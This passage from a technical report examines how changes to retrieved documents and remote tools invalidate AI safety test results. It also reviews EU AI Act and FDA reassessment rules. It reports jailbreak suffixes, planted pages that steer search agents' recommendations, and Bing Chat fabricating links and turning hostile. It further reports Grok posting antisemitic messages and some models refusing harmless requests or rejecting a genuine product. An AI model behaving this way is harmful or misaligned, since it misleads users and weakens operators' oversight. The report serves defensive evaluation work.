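The version numbers were accurate in all seven cases, but they didn't cover everything that affected the tools' behaviour. For the first four tools, the team had pinned a local program that passed each question to an online service, and the service could change while the program stayed the same. The other three tools ran locally, but they were built with a software kit that accepts a range of versions of an input-checking library. When the team reinstalled the servers, the installer chose a version from that range, and this changed the wording of the error messages that agents use to correct failed calls.

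Seven in 59 is about 12%, but this isn't an estimate for tools in general, because the sample is small and the team chose servers that needed no access key and had reputable publishers. At least 18 of the tools returned only errors from the start, so the team learned little about their normal behaviour from the test calls. The count also leaves out three tools whose responses changed because of the team's own equipment or testing software. One of these, a file tool, began to list a second folder after someone renamed something on the computer where it ran, which shows that a local tool can depend on the state of the machine as well as on its own code.

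### What a definition hash misses

An operator can detect some of these changes by hashing each tool's name, description and input schema, as with a corpus, and comparing the hash with the previous one whenever the client fetches the tool list. This would detect the extra sentence in the train-ticket tool's description, but wouldn't show whether it matters.

A definition hash can't detect a change in the responses alone, because the responses aren't part of the definition. Some tools have an output schema, which defines the form their results should take. The specification's second weather example returns a temperature of 22.5 in Celsius. If the service switched to Fahrenheit, it would return 72.5 for the same temperature. The output schema requires only a number, so the new result would pass.

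Chen, Zhang and colleagues propose comparing the responses themselves. When an operator first approves a tool, software sends it many valid calls and saves the responses as a reference. Later it repeats some or all of the calls and calculates the average difference:

*D* = (1/*m*) Σ *d*(saved response *i*, new response *i*)

Here *m* is the number of calls, and *d* is the difference between two responses to the same call, from 0 to 1. If *D* exceeds the tool's normal variation by more than a set margin, the agent doesn't use the tool until somebody has checked it. Unlike replay, this method calls the live tool and uses the saved responses only for comparison.

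### New data or a changed function

Suppose the council approves its opening-hours tool in June, saves the responses to four calls about the town's swimming pool and a building that doesn't exist, and repeats the calls in August. The table shows what the council would find in two cases. In the first, the pool has shortened its Saturday hours, starting in September. In the second, the service has started to report times in Coordinated Universal Time, which is an hour behind British summer time.

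| Call | Saved in June | August, new hours | August, new time zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, Saturday 2 May | 10:00–16:00 | 10:00–16:00 | 09:00–15:00 |
| Pool, Saturday 5 September | 10:00–16:00 | 10:00–13:00 | 09:00–15:00 |
| Pool, Sunday 3 May | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Building that doesn't exist | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| **Share of calls changed** | | **1 in 4** | **2 in 4** |

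The tool's name, description, input schema and version number are the same in all three columns, so a definition hash would not detect a change. Comparing the responses reveals one in both cases. The first is an intended update, and the assistant should use the new hours. In the second, the tool's behaviour has changed, and the assistant would send people to the pool an hour early.

The size of the difference doesn't distinguish the two cases. If the pool had changed its hours on many future dates and the council had tested more of them, the legitimate update would have produced the larger difference. The call about 2 May is more informative, because that day had already passed in June and its hours shouldn't change afterwards. (The service might still correct an error in its old records, so the council should ask before it stops using the tool.)

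Operators can therefore divide their test calls into those whose answers may change and those whose answers shouldn't. Past dates, unit conversions and invalid requests are good choices for the second group. For a question about today's weather, which has no fixed answer, software can check that the response is about the right city and that the temperature is plausible for the season.

An automatic test without this division will reject good updates. In a separate experiment, Chen, Zhang and colleagues altered real tools' responses in several ways, some imitating legitimate updates. The stricter of their tests rejected every legitimate update that changed an answer. After such a rejection, the operator has to approve the new behaviour and record a new reference.

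### Changes that the test calls don't reach

A comparison can detect a change only if one of the calls triggers it. If a change affects a share *φ* of possible calls and the operator draws *m* calls at random, the chance that at least one of them reveals it is

1 − (1 − *φ*)ᵐ

If a change affects one call in twenty, ten test calls have a 40% chance of revealing it and 32 have an 81% chance. A tool whose responses normally vary is harder to check, because the operator has to allow a margin for that variation and small changes can fall within it.

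Chen, Zhang and colleagues applied one of their automatic rules to the last round of the 77-day study, with up to 32 calls per tool. The rule rejected only three of the seven tools that had changed. For three of the other four, they had saved just one test call, which made the rule's margin larger than the greatest possible difference, so it could not have rejected those tools.

They also tested whether the method protects an agent. They replaced several tools with altered versions that returned some wrong values, and gave an agent 16 tasks that used them. Without checks, the agent received at least one wrong value in 15 tasks. With up to 512 test calls per tool, that number fell to nine. The remaining wrong values came from two tools. One of them does calculations on a table of numbers that the user stored earlier. The test calls referred to tables that didn't exist, so the original and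 the altered tool returned the same error. The benchmark's measure of success was 100% with and without the altered tools, so an operator who watched only that measure would not have noticed the problem.

This kind of check also partly defends against someone deliberately replacing a trusted tool with a harmful one. But it compares only what the tool returns, so it can't reveal what else the tool does with the information it receives. An operator also can't safely repeat calls that send messages or make payments, except on a test copy of the service.

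### Which tools an operator can pin

An operator can pin a tool that runs on the operator's own computer and doesn't consult an online service. To do this, the operator has to save the program, the exact version of every library and the machine's settings, because the server's version number doesn't fix these. Saving the installed files is safer than saving a list of versions, since reinstalling from the list may fail later.

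A remote service stays fixed only if its provider keeps the old version running. The operator can ask for this in a contract, and should ask whether the promise covers the data as well as the software. A public weather service would be useless with fixed data, so it makes sense for the provider to keep the software fixed and the data current. Without any promise, the operator can save responses to use in tests and keep comparing new ones with them, but it will learn of a change only after it happens.

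## Whether a safety result holds after the sources change

An operator who relies on the live web or a remote tool will eventually run a system on material that didn't exist during testing. The same happens when a company adds documents to its own corpus. If the test measured safety, the operator may have released the system to the public because the system passed.

A common kind of safety test involves sending the system requests it should refuse, such as requests for help with a crime. The failure rate is the share of these requests to which the system gives harmful help. Suppose the council's assistant has a failure rate of 2% in June, and the council accepts anything below 3%. By September the index has changed, but the model and prompt are the same. The council needs to know whether the 2% still applies.

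### What has to stay the same

A safety test consists of cases, and each case combines a request with the text that the system retrieved for it. The tester can sort the cases into kinds, for example by whether the text contains the answer to a harmful question. If *q*ₖ is the share of cases of kind *k*, and *f*ₖ is the failure rate for that kind, the overall failure rate is

*F* = Σ *q*ₖ *f*ₖ

New sources change the shares. If the kinds are narrow enough, the failure rate for each kind stays the same, because it depends on the model, prompt and settings. The overall rate then changes by

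*F*(new) − *F*(old) = Σ [*q*ₖ(new) − *q*ₖ(old)] *f*ₖ

The result carries over if the mix of requests and texts stays similar, because every difference in the brackets is then close to zero. It also carries over if the system treats each request the same way whatever it reads, as long as people keep sending similar requests. If neither condition holds, the old rate is still right only if increases and decreases happen to cancel.

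The formula also implies that the overall failure rate can't change by more than the share of cases that moved to a different kind of text, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest failure rates. But the tester has to know those rates to calculate this limit, and a test can't measure the failure rate for a kind of text it didn't include.

### Harmless documents and harmful answers

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested whether a system's behaviour depends on what it reads simply because some documents contain harmful information. If so, an operator could solve the problem by keeping those documents out. The study put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models. Each model answered each question once on its own and once with five paragraphs that BM25 had retrieved from a June 2024 copy of English Wikipedia. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to classify text as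 safe or unsafe, judged the responses.

Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe responses with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of risk categories in which it gave them rose from seven to all 16.

The team then had two models check the retrieved paragraphs and counted a set of five as unsafe if both models flagged at least one paragraph. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. The table shows how often five of the models gave an unsafe response in each situation.

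| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

The formula gives Llama-3-8B an overall unsafe response rate of 0.947 × 7.9 + 0.053 × 31.5, or about 9.2%. Its responses were four times as likely to be unsafe with unsafe documents as with safe ones, but unsafe documents were so rare that 82% of its unsafe responses came with safe documents. Removing every unsafe document would have lowered the overall rate only to about 8%.

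The team read a sample of these responses and found that the models sometimes used harmless information for harmful purposes. In one case, a model used a document on how to counter climate change denial to write a speech promoting that denial. In other cases, the model added harmful details from its own knowledge, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly uses requests without documents, doesn't fully transfer to summarising sources.

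The model's instructions also differed between the two settings, so the documents may not account for the whole increase. Gemma-7B's low rates are misleading too. It correctly answered only 42.5% of the harmless questions whose answers were in the documents and refused 22.2% of them, so it may have seemed safe partly because it was bad at finding information.

Whether an attack on a model succeeds also depends on the documents. The team used software to find additions to a question that would make Llama-3-8B comply with a harmful request. Additions that worked without retrieval mostly failed with it. Additions developed against five fixed documents worked less well in the final test, because the altered question retrieved different documents. An operator who tests only known attacks on one snapshot could therefore miss attacks that work on another.

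### When the answer is in the documents

Wikipedia paragraphs on the subject of a harmful question may or may not contain its answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated these cases. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles answer, and used 346 of them to test five open models in four conditions:

- no documents
- documents that include an oracle document, which contains the answer
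- on-topic documents that don't contain the answer
- random documents on harmless subjects.

The researchers chose the documents themselves, so a poor retriever couldn't make a model look safe by missing the dangerous article. The table shows the percentage of harmful questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | No documents | Oracle | On-topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
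| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |

These figures measure accuracy, so a high number means the model often gave the user the dangerous information. Claude Opus 4.7 compared each response with a reference answer, and people who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with at least 95% of them.

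The researchers measured harmfulness separately from accuracy, counting a response as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it. The harmfulness rates were lower than the accuracy figures. Some correct answers described historical events, and others said the information was for education only. The researchers think the classifiers should probably have flagged many of the historical answers. A response can also be harmful but inaccurate, for example if it gives dangerous advice that differs from the reference answer. The classifiers agreed only moderately in most comparisons, so a tester who reports a harmfulness rate also has to say which classifier produced it.

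On both measures, all five models did worst with an oracle document and best with random ones. With on-topic documents, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were judged about as safe as without documents, or safer. Phi's responses were judged slightly more harmful than without documents, and Qwen's clearly more harmful.

A model may refuse because a request is dangerous or because its documents don't cover the subject. The random documents made the models look safer partly by making the second kind of refusal more common. Those refusals last only until somebody adds a document that covers the subject. A tester who records the reason for each refusal can see how much of a good result depends on gaps in the corpus.

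### How a new mix changes the rate

The accuracy figures can show what happens when such gaps close. Suppose that 5% of the harmful questions people send to a system have their answer in its index, and that the system retrieves on-topic documents for the rest. These shares are invented. With Llama-3.1-8B, the percentage of harmful questions answered correctly would be

0.95 × 4.3 + 0.05 × 41.3 ≈ 6.2

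If the operator then adds a large collection of documents and the share rises to 30%, it becomes

0.70 × 4.3 + 0.30 × 41.3 = 15.4

The weights are the same in both calculations. Each additional percentage point in the share adds 0.37 percentage points to the rate, so the rate would exceed an operator's limit of 8% once the share exceeded 10%. The same calculation for two other models gives a second reason for caution.

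| Model | Correct answers, 5% in the index | Correct answers, 30% in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12.0% | 28.6% |
| Phi-4-14B | 14.1% | 21.2% |

Of the two larger models, Gemma is safer with the first mix and Phi is safer with the second. The ranking reverses when about 10.6% of the questions have their answer in the index. Changing the sources can therefore reverse a safety ranking even if each model responds to each kind of document as before.

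The share can also rise without any new documents. In Irankhah and Arif's tests, a neural retriever found relevant passages for more questions than BM25 did. If an operator replaces BM25 with a neural retriever, it may also retrieve dangerous answers that were already in the corpus.

A real corpus won't divide so neatly, because some questions will retrieve documents on unrelated subjects and a document may contain only part of an answer. The 15.4% figure also concerns correct answers to harmful questions, so it isn't a rate of judged harmfulness.

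### Whether the content makes a difference

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* that the decline in safety is "largely independent of retrieved context itself". If this were true without qualification, an operator could run a safety test once with retrieval switched on and apply the result to any corpus.

One study tested four small open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini without retrieval, with Wikipedia and with the open web. On one set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini refused 75% without retrieval, 68% with Wikipedia, and 57% or 63% with the web, depending on the agent software. Each figure has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points, but most of the other models showed a similar decline.

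To find the cause, the team built three Wikipedia agents on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. One retrieved a single document. Another searched four times and retrieved ten documents each time. The third also searched four times, but with better queries. In a test on a separate set of factual claims, these queries roughly tripled the share of relevant documents it found. Most of the drop in safety came with the first document. Adding more documents lowered safety only slightly further, and better queries often improved it a little.

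These results are good evidence that the amount and accuracy of retrieval made little difference in this system. But all three agents searched for material related to the request, and none read random documents, so the experiment can't separate the effect of relevant text from the effect of any text. Switching retrieval on also gave the model new instructions, which Yu and colleagues mention as a possible cause.

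Indira Saravanan and Fraser did test random documents, and found the opposite of what a general effect of retrieval would produce. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) made the same comparison with different requests in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*. They gave eight open models, with 3 to 32 billion weights, 320 harmful requests and saved copies of real web pages. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

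| What the model read | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.80 |
| A page on another subject | 1.72 |
| A relevant page that opposes the requested behaviour | 2.25 |
| A relevant page that helps with it | 2.91 |

Pages relevant to the request raised the average, even when they consisted of warnings or safety advice. The increase from these opposing pages appeared in seven of the eight models and was statistically reliable in five. Pages on other subjects did not raise the average, although they included dangerous material.

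A further test with two of the models helps explain why. The team measured the probability that a response would begin with a word typical of refusals. For Qwen2.5-14B, this was 92% without a page and 30% with a relevant opposing page. After GPT-4o replaced the page's terms specific to the dangerous subject but kept its disapproving tone, the probability rose back to 81%. The harmful details in the responses were also mostly absent from the pages. The team concludes that a relevant page can prompt a model to use dangerous knowledge it already has.

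The two benchmarks give different results for on-topic documents that don't contain the answer. Most models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* were no more harmful with these documents, while most of those that Nawal and colleagues tested became more harmful even when given a warning. This may be because the requests in *RAG-Safety-Bench* are for particular facts from Wikipedia articles, which a small model may not have learned, while many of the requests in the other study need only general knowledge.

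The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the claim by Yu and colleagues. Once a system has one relevant document, adding more may matter little, but the subject of the documents and whether they contain the answer do matter, so a test on one corpus can't show that a result holds for every corpus.

### Two chatbots that read about themselves

A test before release also can't include what people write in response to the release. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft announced a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. According to the timeline in Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* (2024), the news site Ars Technica reported three days later that a user had tricked the chatbot into revealing its secrets.

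A Reddit user then had the chatbot read that report. The chatbot dismissed it as a hoax and made up article titles and links as proof, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article* (2023). When the user repeated the conversation later, the chatbot only disagreed with the content. Harrison Dupré reported in *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist* that the chatbot was then hostile to the journalist who had written about this exchange.

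The web supplied the articles, and no test before 7 February could have included them. But the same article led to two different reactions, so it can't have been the only cause. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of public testing, gave an explanation that didn't involve the web. Microsoft said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*, Microsoft also thought the model sometimes copied the tone of the person it was talking to.

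The system was also changing. Microsoft told Fortune (2023) that it had updated the service several times in response to users. The second conversation may have gone better because of an update, a difference in what the user typed, or chance. Microsoft later limited users to five questions per session and 50 per day. Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior* reported that the company also planned to send the model four times as much retrieved text. This was meant to improve factual answers, but the model would then have been running under different conditions from any earlier safety test.

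The second case involves Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Late on 7 July 2025, xAI installed a software update that accidentally restored old instructions, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One instruction, eWeek reports, was not to be afraid of offending people. The next day Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours. Musk, by contrast, said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to PolitiFact (2025).

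On 15 July, xAI issued a statement about Grok 4, its newest model, which Willison (2025) quotes. The company said that when users asked the model for its surname, it had none, so it searched the internet. The search found a viral meme about Grok's own output in the earlier incident, and the model repeated the name from the meme.

Changed web content can explain why this particular name came up in the second incident, but not why the model searched for a surname or treated a joke as a fact about itself. xAI couldn't remove the meme from the web, so it stopped the behaviour by changing the prompt. Tech Edition's *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler* (2025) reports that the new instructions told Grok to base its views on its own analysis and not on what earlier versions, Musk or xAI had said. The account of the cause comes from xAI, and outsiders can't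 repeat the searches as they were that week.

Neither case is a controlled experiment, so neither shows how often such failures happen. They do show that a test on older sources leaves out news and jokes about the system itself. A tester could write imitation articles of this sort in advance, including hostile ones.

### From small open models to frontier search agents

Most of the evidence on harmful requests comes from open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because sending them the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. Larger models may refuse more reliably, and companies usually add filters that these experiments lacked.

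Results for commercial models vary widely. In the Wikipedia tests, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe responses more than tripled, to about 13%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reached about 1%. Nawal and colleagues found that relevant opposing pages raised harmfulness by less than 0.1 points on GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with an average of 0.45 on the open models. The increases on two Gemini models were 0.39 and 0.61. All of these models are now old. Results from small open models are therefore a reasonable warning that retrieval can weaken safety, but they can't be used to estimate the rate for any particular frontier system.

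A 2026 study tested newer search agents on a different kind of failure, in which the user asks a harmless question but someone else has planted misleading pages. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a real case, in which a website posing as an American think tank published more than half a million words in nine days as part of an Israeli-funded effort to influence chatbots' answers.

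For *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They saved real Google results for each question and replaced one or three of the top results with fabricated pages that promoted a particular product or service. They counted how often each of 13 models recommended it. The table shows six of the models, with the average over all the attacks and the results for the two strongest. The first used three apparently independent pages that agreed with one another, and the second used an official-looking page and two others that cited it.

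| Model | All attacks | False agreement | False authority with citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

The other search results stayed the same, so the differences between attacks on one model come from the planted pages. Gemini 3 Flash's failure rate ranged from 2.3% to 72.7% depending on the attack. The behaviour of some models from 2026 still depends strongly on retrieved text.

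In each family with more than one model in the study, the smaller or cheaper versions failed more often. But size doesn't reliably predict safety across families, since GPT-5.4-mini did far better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The software around a model also matters. OpenClaw, a widely used agent program, made two models safer but made Gemini 3 Flash more likely to trust false authorities.

Even the best results apply only to the kinds of request tested. In a smaller experiment, agents had to decide whether to install add-ons called skills. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted fabricated skills in 17 of 18 cases when several planted pages agreed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake and rejected OpenClaw, a genuine product, in eight of ten cases with no planted pages.

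The zeros for Claude Sonnet 4.6 also come from small samples. It faced each attack 44 times, and a model with a true failure rate of 6% on an attack would still pass all 44 trials about 7% of the time. The study didn't include harmful requests or the strongest models of late 2026. It is good evidence that planted pages can mislead current search agents, but it doesn't show how often those agents would help with a dangerous request after reading a relevant page.

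### Testing the worst case, limiting the claim, or testing again

One remedy is to test the system on the most dangerous documents it could plausibly retrieve. The overall failure rate is an average across types of cases, so it can't be higher than the rate for the worst type. If a system is acceptably safe when given an oracle document for every harmful question, it will stay acceptably safe however many such documents enter the index.

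This standard can be too strict. An operator with an 8% limit on correct answers would reject Llama-3.1-8B for its 41.3% rate, although its rate with the first mix in the example was 6.2%. The standard makes most sense for harms so serious that the operator can't accept even a few failures. Making a system more suspicious of sources can also lead it to reject good ones, so the tester should include harmless requests and genuine pages.

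The tester also has to guess which documents are worst. False agreement worked best against Gemini 3 Flash, while false authority with citations worked best against most of the other models. Before February 2023, few testers would have thought to test a news report about the chatbot itself.

The operator can instead limit the claim to the sources tested. The council could state that its assistant failed on 2% of the harmful requests in a named test set when it used the corpus with hash 3534 and the model and prompt of that date. That statement remains true after someone edits a page, but it no longer covers the public service. A claim about "trusted sources" would be too vague, since models gave many unsafe answers even when supplied with Wikipedia paragraphs that had passed a safety check.

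A more durable claim would name a condition the operator can check. For example, the operator might say that the result applies as long as no more than 10% of harmful test questions retrieve a document containing the answer. This works for an operator's own corpus. A system that searches the live web has no corpus to name, and a list of permitted websites is only a partial substitute because those websites can change.

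The third remedy is to monitor the sources and test again when they change. After each update, the operator can run the retriever alone on the harmful test questions and count how many it now retrieves an answer for. If the count has risen, or the retrieved documents cover new subjects, the operator can repeat the full test. The same check is also needed when a tool starts to return different information under the same version number.

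Screening new pages with a safety classifier would miss too many dangerous ones. Nawal and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3, given the page alone, flagged only 39% of pages that directly helped with a harmful request. Given the request and the page together, it flagged 86% of the tested pairs, which included both helpful and opposing pages. That rate fell to 35% when they replaced the harmful request with a neutral one to summarise the page. The classifier's output depended mostly on the request, so it is a poor test of whether the documents have become more dangerous.

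Repeated tests also need enough questions. With 346 questions and a true rate of 6.2%, the margin of error is about 2.5 points either way. Two such tests would almost certainly reveal a rise to 15.4% but would often miss a rise to 8%. Comparing the results question by question, as in Ning and Li's audit, makes small changes easier to detect.

An operator with a pinned corpus can limit its safety claim and retest before each major update, so that users never receive answers from an untested snapshot. With live search, a new page may reach users before the operator has seen it, so the operator has more reason to test on worst-case documents before release and monitor the system's answers afterwards. The law may also require a new assessment, whatever the operator's own tests show.

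## When the rules require a new assessment

An operator may have a legal duty to reassess a system after its sources change, even if the operator's own tests found no problem. In the European Union this duty comes from the AI Act, a 2024 law that sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some are part of regulated products that need outside safety certification, such as many medical devices. Others serve purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. An assistant that gives library opening hours belongs to neither group.

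The provider of a high-risk system (usually the company that develops and sells it) must complete a conformity assessment before releasing it. The assessment shows whether the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those for risk management, human oversight and accuracy. If somebody later makes a "substantial modification", the Act treats the result as a new system, which needs a new assessment.

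### Duties postponed to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed purposes, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

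Most of the standards are still unpublished. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management.

The postponement formally covers the rules that define high-risk systems and most duties of the companies that supply or use them. The rules on conformity assessment and monitoring after release are in other parts of the Act, which began to apply in August 2026. But those rules concern only high-risk systems, so the natural reading is that nobody has to reassess a system under them before December 2027.

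A system already on the market when the duties begin doesn't have to meet them unless its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Refreshing a document index probably isn't a change of design, while replacing the whole search component might be. The exemption gives providers a reason to release systems before the duties begin and avoid major design changes afterwards.

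### What counts as a substantial modification

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a page that reproduces parts of the Act, includes the full definition. A change to a released system is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the first conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

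The definition doesn't mention weights or version numbers, so a source change can qualify even if the model stays the same. A new model version can fall outside the definition if the provider planned for it.

The Act's introduction is slightly stricter. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, a new assessment is appropriate after any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. Introductory paragraphs help courts interpret a law but don't override its articles. A provider who can show that compliance is unaffected therefore has a good argument against reassessment, but needs test results to support it.

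The same paragraph makes an exception for systems that "continue to 'learn'" after release, if the provider determined the changes in advance and assessed them. A grounded system with fixed weights doesn't learn in the usual sense, so this exception may not cover a new index. That may not matter, because the definition excludes every planned change, whether or not the system learns.

A changed document may not count as a change to the system at all. The Act defines input data as data "provided to or directly acquired by" a system, which the system uses to produce an output. A web page that an assistant opens during a search fits that definition well. On this reading, an edited page is a new input, like a new question from a user, and can't be a substantial modification. An index that the provider builds and supplies with the product looks more like part of the system. The Act doesn't specify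 the boundary between input data and the system.

### Three source changes

The table applies the definition to three changes, assuming that both systems are high-risk and the duties have begun.

| Source change | Clear from the Act | Open to interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| A medical assistant's index takes in new articles every night | No new assessment if the provider planned these updates in the first one | How broad the plan can be, and whether an unplanned article is only input |
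| A recruitment system switches to another search provider | If the intended purpose stays the same, only an unplanned effect on compliance matters | How large a change in accuracy or bias affects compliance |
| The recruitment system gains a new tool | A new assessment if the tool brings an unplanned change of purpose | Whether a tool that serves the same purpose affects compliance |

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels research centre CERRE, discusses several similar cases. Its interpretations have no legal force. Companies including Apple and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series it belongs to, though CERRE says they are not responsible for its contents. In June, CERRE reported that the EU's AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

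The closest case to the medical index in the CERRE report is a recruitment system that a company regularly retrains on the latest twelve months of applications. The kind of data stays the same, but the system may begin to treat some groups differently. CERRE leaves open whether this is a substantial modification. Even planned changes have to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. A provider that planned for new articles on adult medicine could probably add a revised dosage guideline without a new assessment, but adding a collection on treating children might change the intended purpose.

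A planned update can also affect other systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. Following a plan declared in advance, the first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, and its estimates improve. But the second system now receives estimates based on a different population, and its alarms may become less reliable although nobody has changed it. Neither system has clearly undergone a substantial modification, yet the risk to patients may have changed.

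CERRE concludes that when a vendor replaces the language model inside a recruitment system, the need for a new assessment depends partly on whether the first one anticipated the replacement. The same reasoning should apply to a change of search provider. The provider of the recruitment system would have to test whether the new search results make its rankings less accurate or less fair.

Suppose instead that the search company changes its ranking without telling anyone. The definition doesn't specify who must make the change, so it could cover this. However, under the Act, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its new provider. It would be strange for a search company to become responsible for every recruitment system that uses its results whenever it adjusts its ranking. This is a reason to treat such adjustments as changes in input, but no official text settles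 the point.

The European Union's AI Act deals with suppliers mainly through contracts. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any tool or service in it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers offering tools to the public under a free, open-source licence are exempt. The Act doesn't expressly require suppliers to give notice of changes, so a careful provider would put that requirement in the contract.

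In another of CERRE's examples, a retailer adds video analysis to a system that screens job applications, starts using the system for internal promotions, and gives it data on performance and attendance. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment didn't cover them. Because the retailer made several changes at once, the example doesn't show whether adding video analysis alone would count as one.

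CERRE suggests that future guidelines should list external tools and additional data sources among the changes that can alter a system's risks. Giving a recruitment system a calculator to add up years of experience would probably make little difference to its risks, but a tool that lets it reject applicants by email could weaken human oversight, which the Act requires, even though the system's purpose is still recruitment.

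Most grounded systems that researchers have tested are general-purpose chatbots and search agents. These usually have no conformity assessment, so there is no approved baseline for measuring a modification. A company that turns one into a recruitment tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to assess it. CERRE finds the position less clear if employees only use a chatbot to summarise applications.

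### Logs and monitoring after release

A provider can't tell whether a change was substantial without knowing what changed. The Act therefore requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations that could create a risk or lead to a substantial modification.

The logging requirement is specific only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, which must log the database against which they checked each person. For other systems, the Act doesn't list the corpus version or the retrieved text among the items to log. A provider could argue that a log of questions, answers and errors is enough, and an authority could reply that nobody can identify a risky source change from such a log. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs with tool calls and model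 versions are insufficient when people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight.

According to *Record-Keeping*, draft compliance notes by the company BAUER GROUP, organisations that use a high-risk system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act sets the same minimum for providers. An auditor took up the library complaint after three months, so six months would have been long enough, but only if the log contained the text of the page.

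Providers must also monitor their systems after release. aai-institute's *Record Keeping* quotes the Act's definition, which covers everything a provider does to collect and review experience from a system's use. A provider could include regular tests on current sources, although the definition doesn't mention them. The 2026 amendment replaced the European Commission's planned compulsory template for monitoring plans with guidance and a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027.

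Monitoring and reassessment have different purposes. If monitoring shows that an edited web page has made a system dangerous, the provider has to correct the problem even if the edit was only a new input. The Act therefore still covers such changes, but it relies on the provider to notice them after they have reached users.

### Change plans for American medical devices

The United States has a more detailed procedure for approving changes to medical devices in advance. Normally, a manufacturer must file a new submission with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without another submission.

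The FDA's guidance on plans for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes, specific enough for the manufacturer to test each one.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers data management, retraining, performance tests with pass marks, and how the manufacturer will release updates and inform users.
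3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

A change that fails its tests shouldn't go ahead under the plan. The device also has to keep its intended use, and a manufacturer generally needs a new submission to alter the plan itself.

The law refers to changes to a device, not just to its model. A manufacturer could therefore reasonably propose a plan for changing a document index that it supplies as part of the device. The plan might name the permitted journals, specify a test of dosage questions and require the manufacturer to restore the old index if the new one fails. This is an interpretation, since the guidance deals mainly with retraining and changes to a device's inputs and sets out no procedure for retrieved documents.

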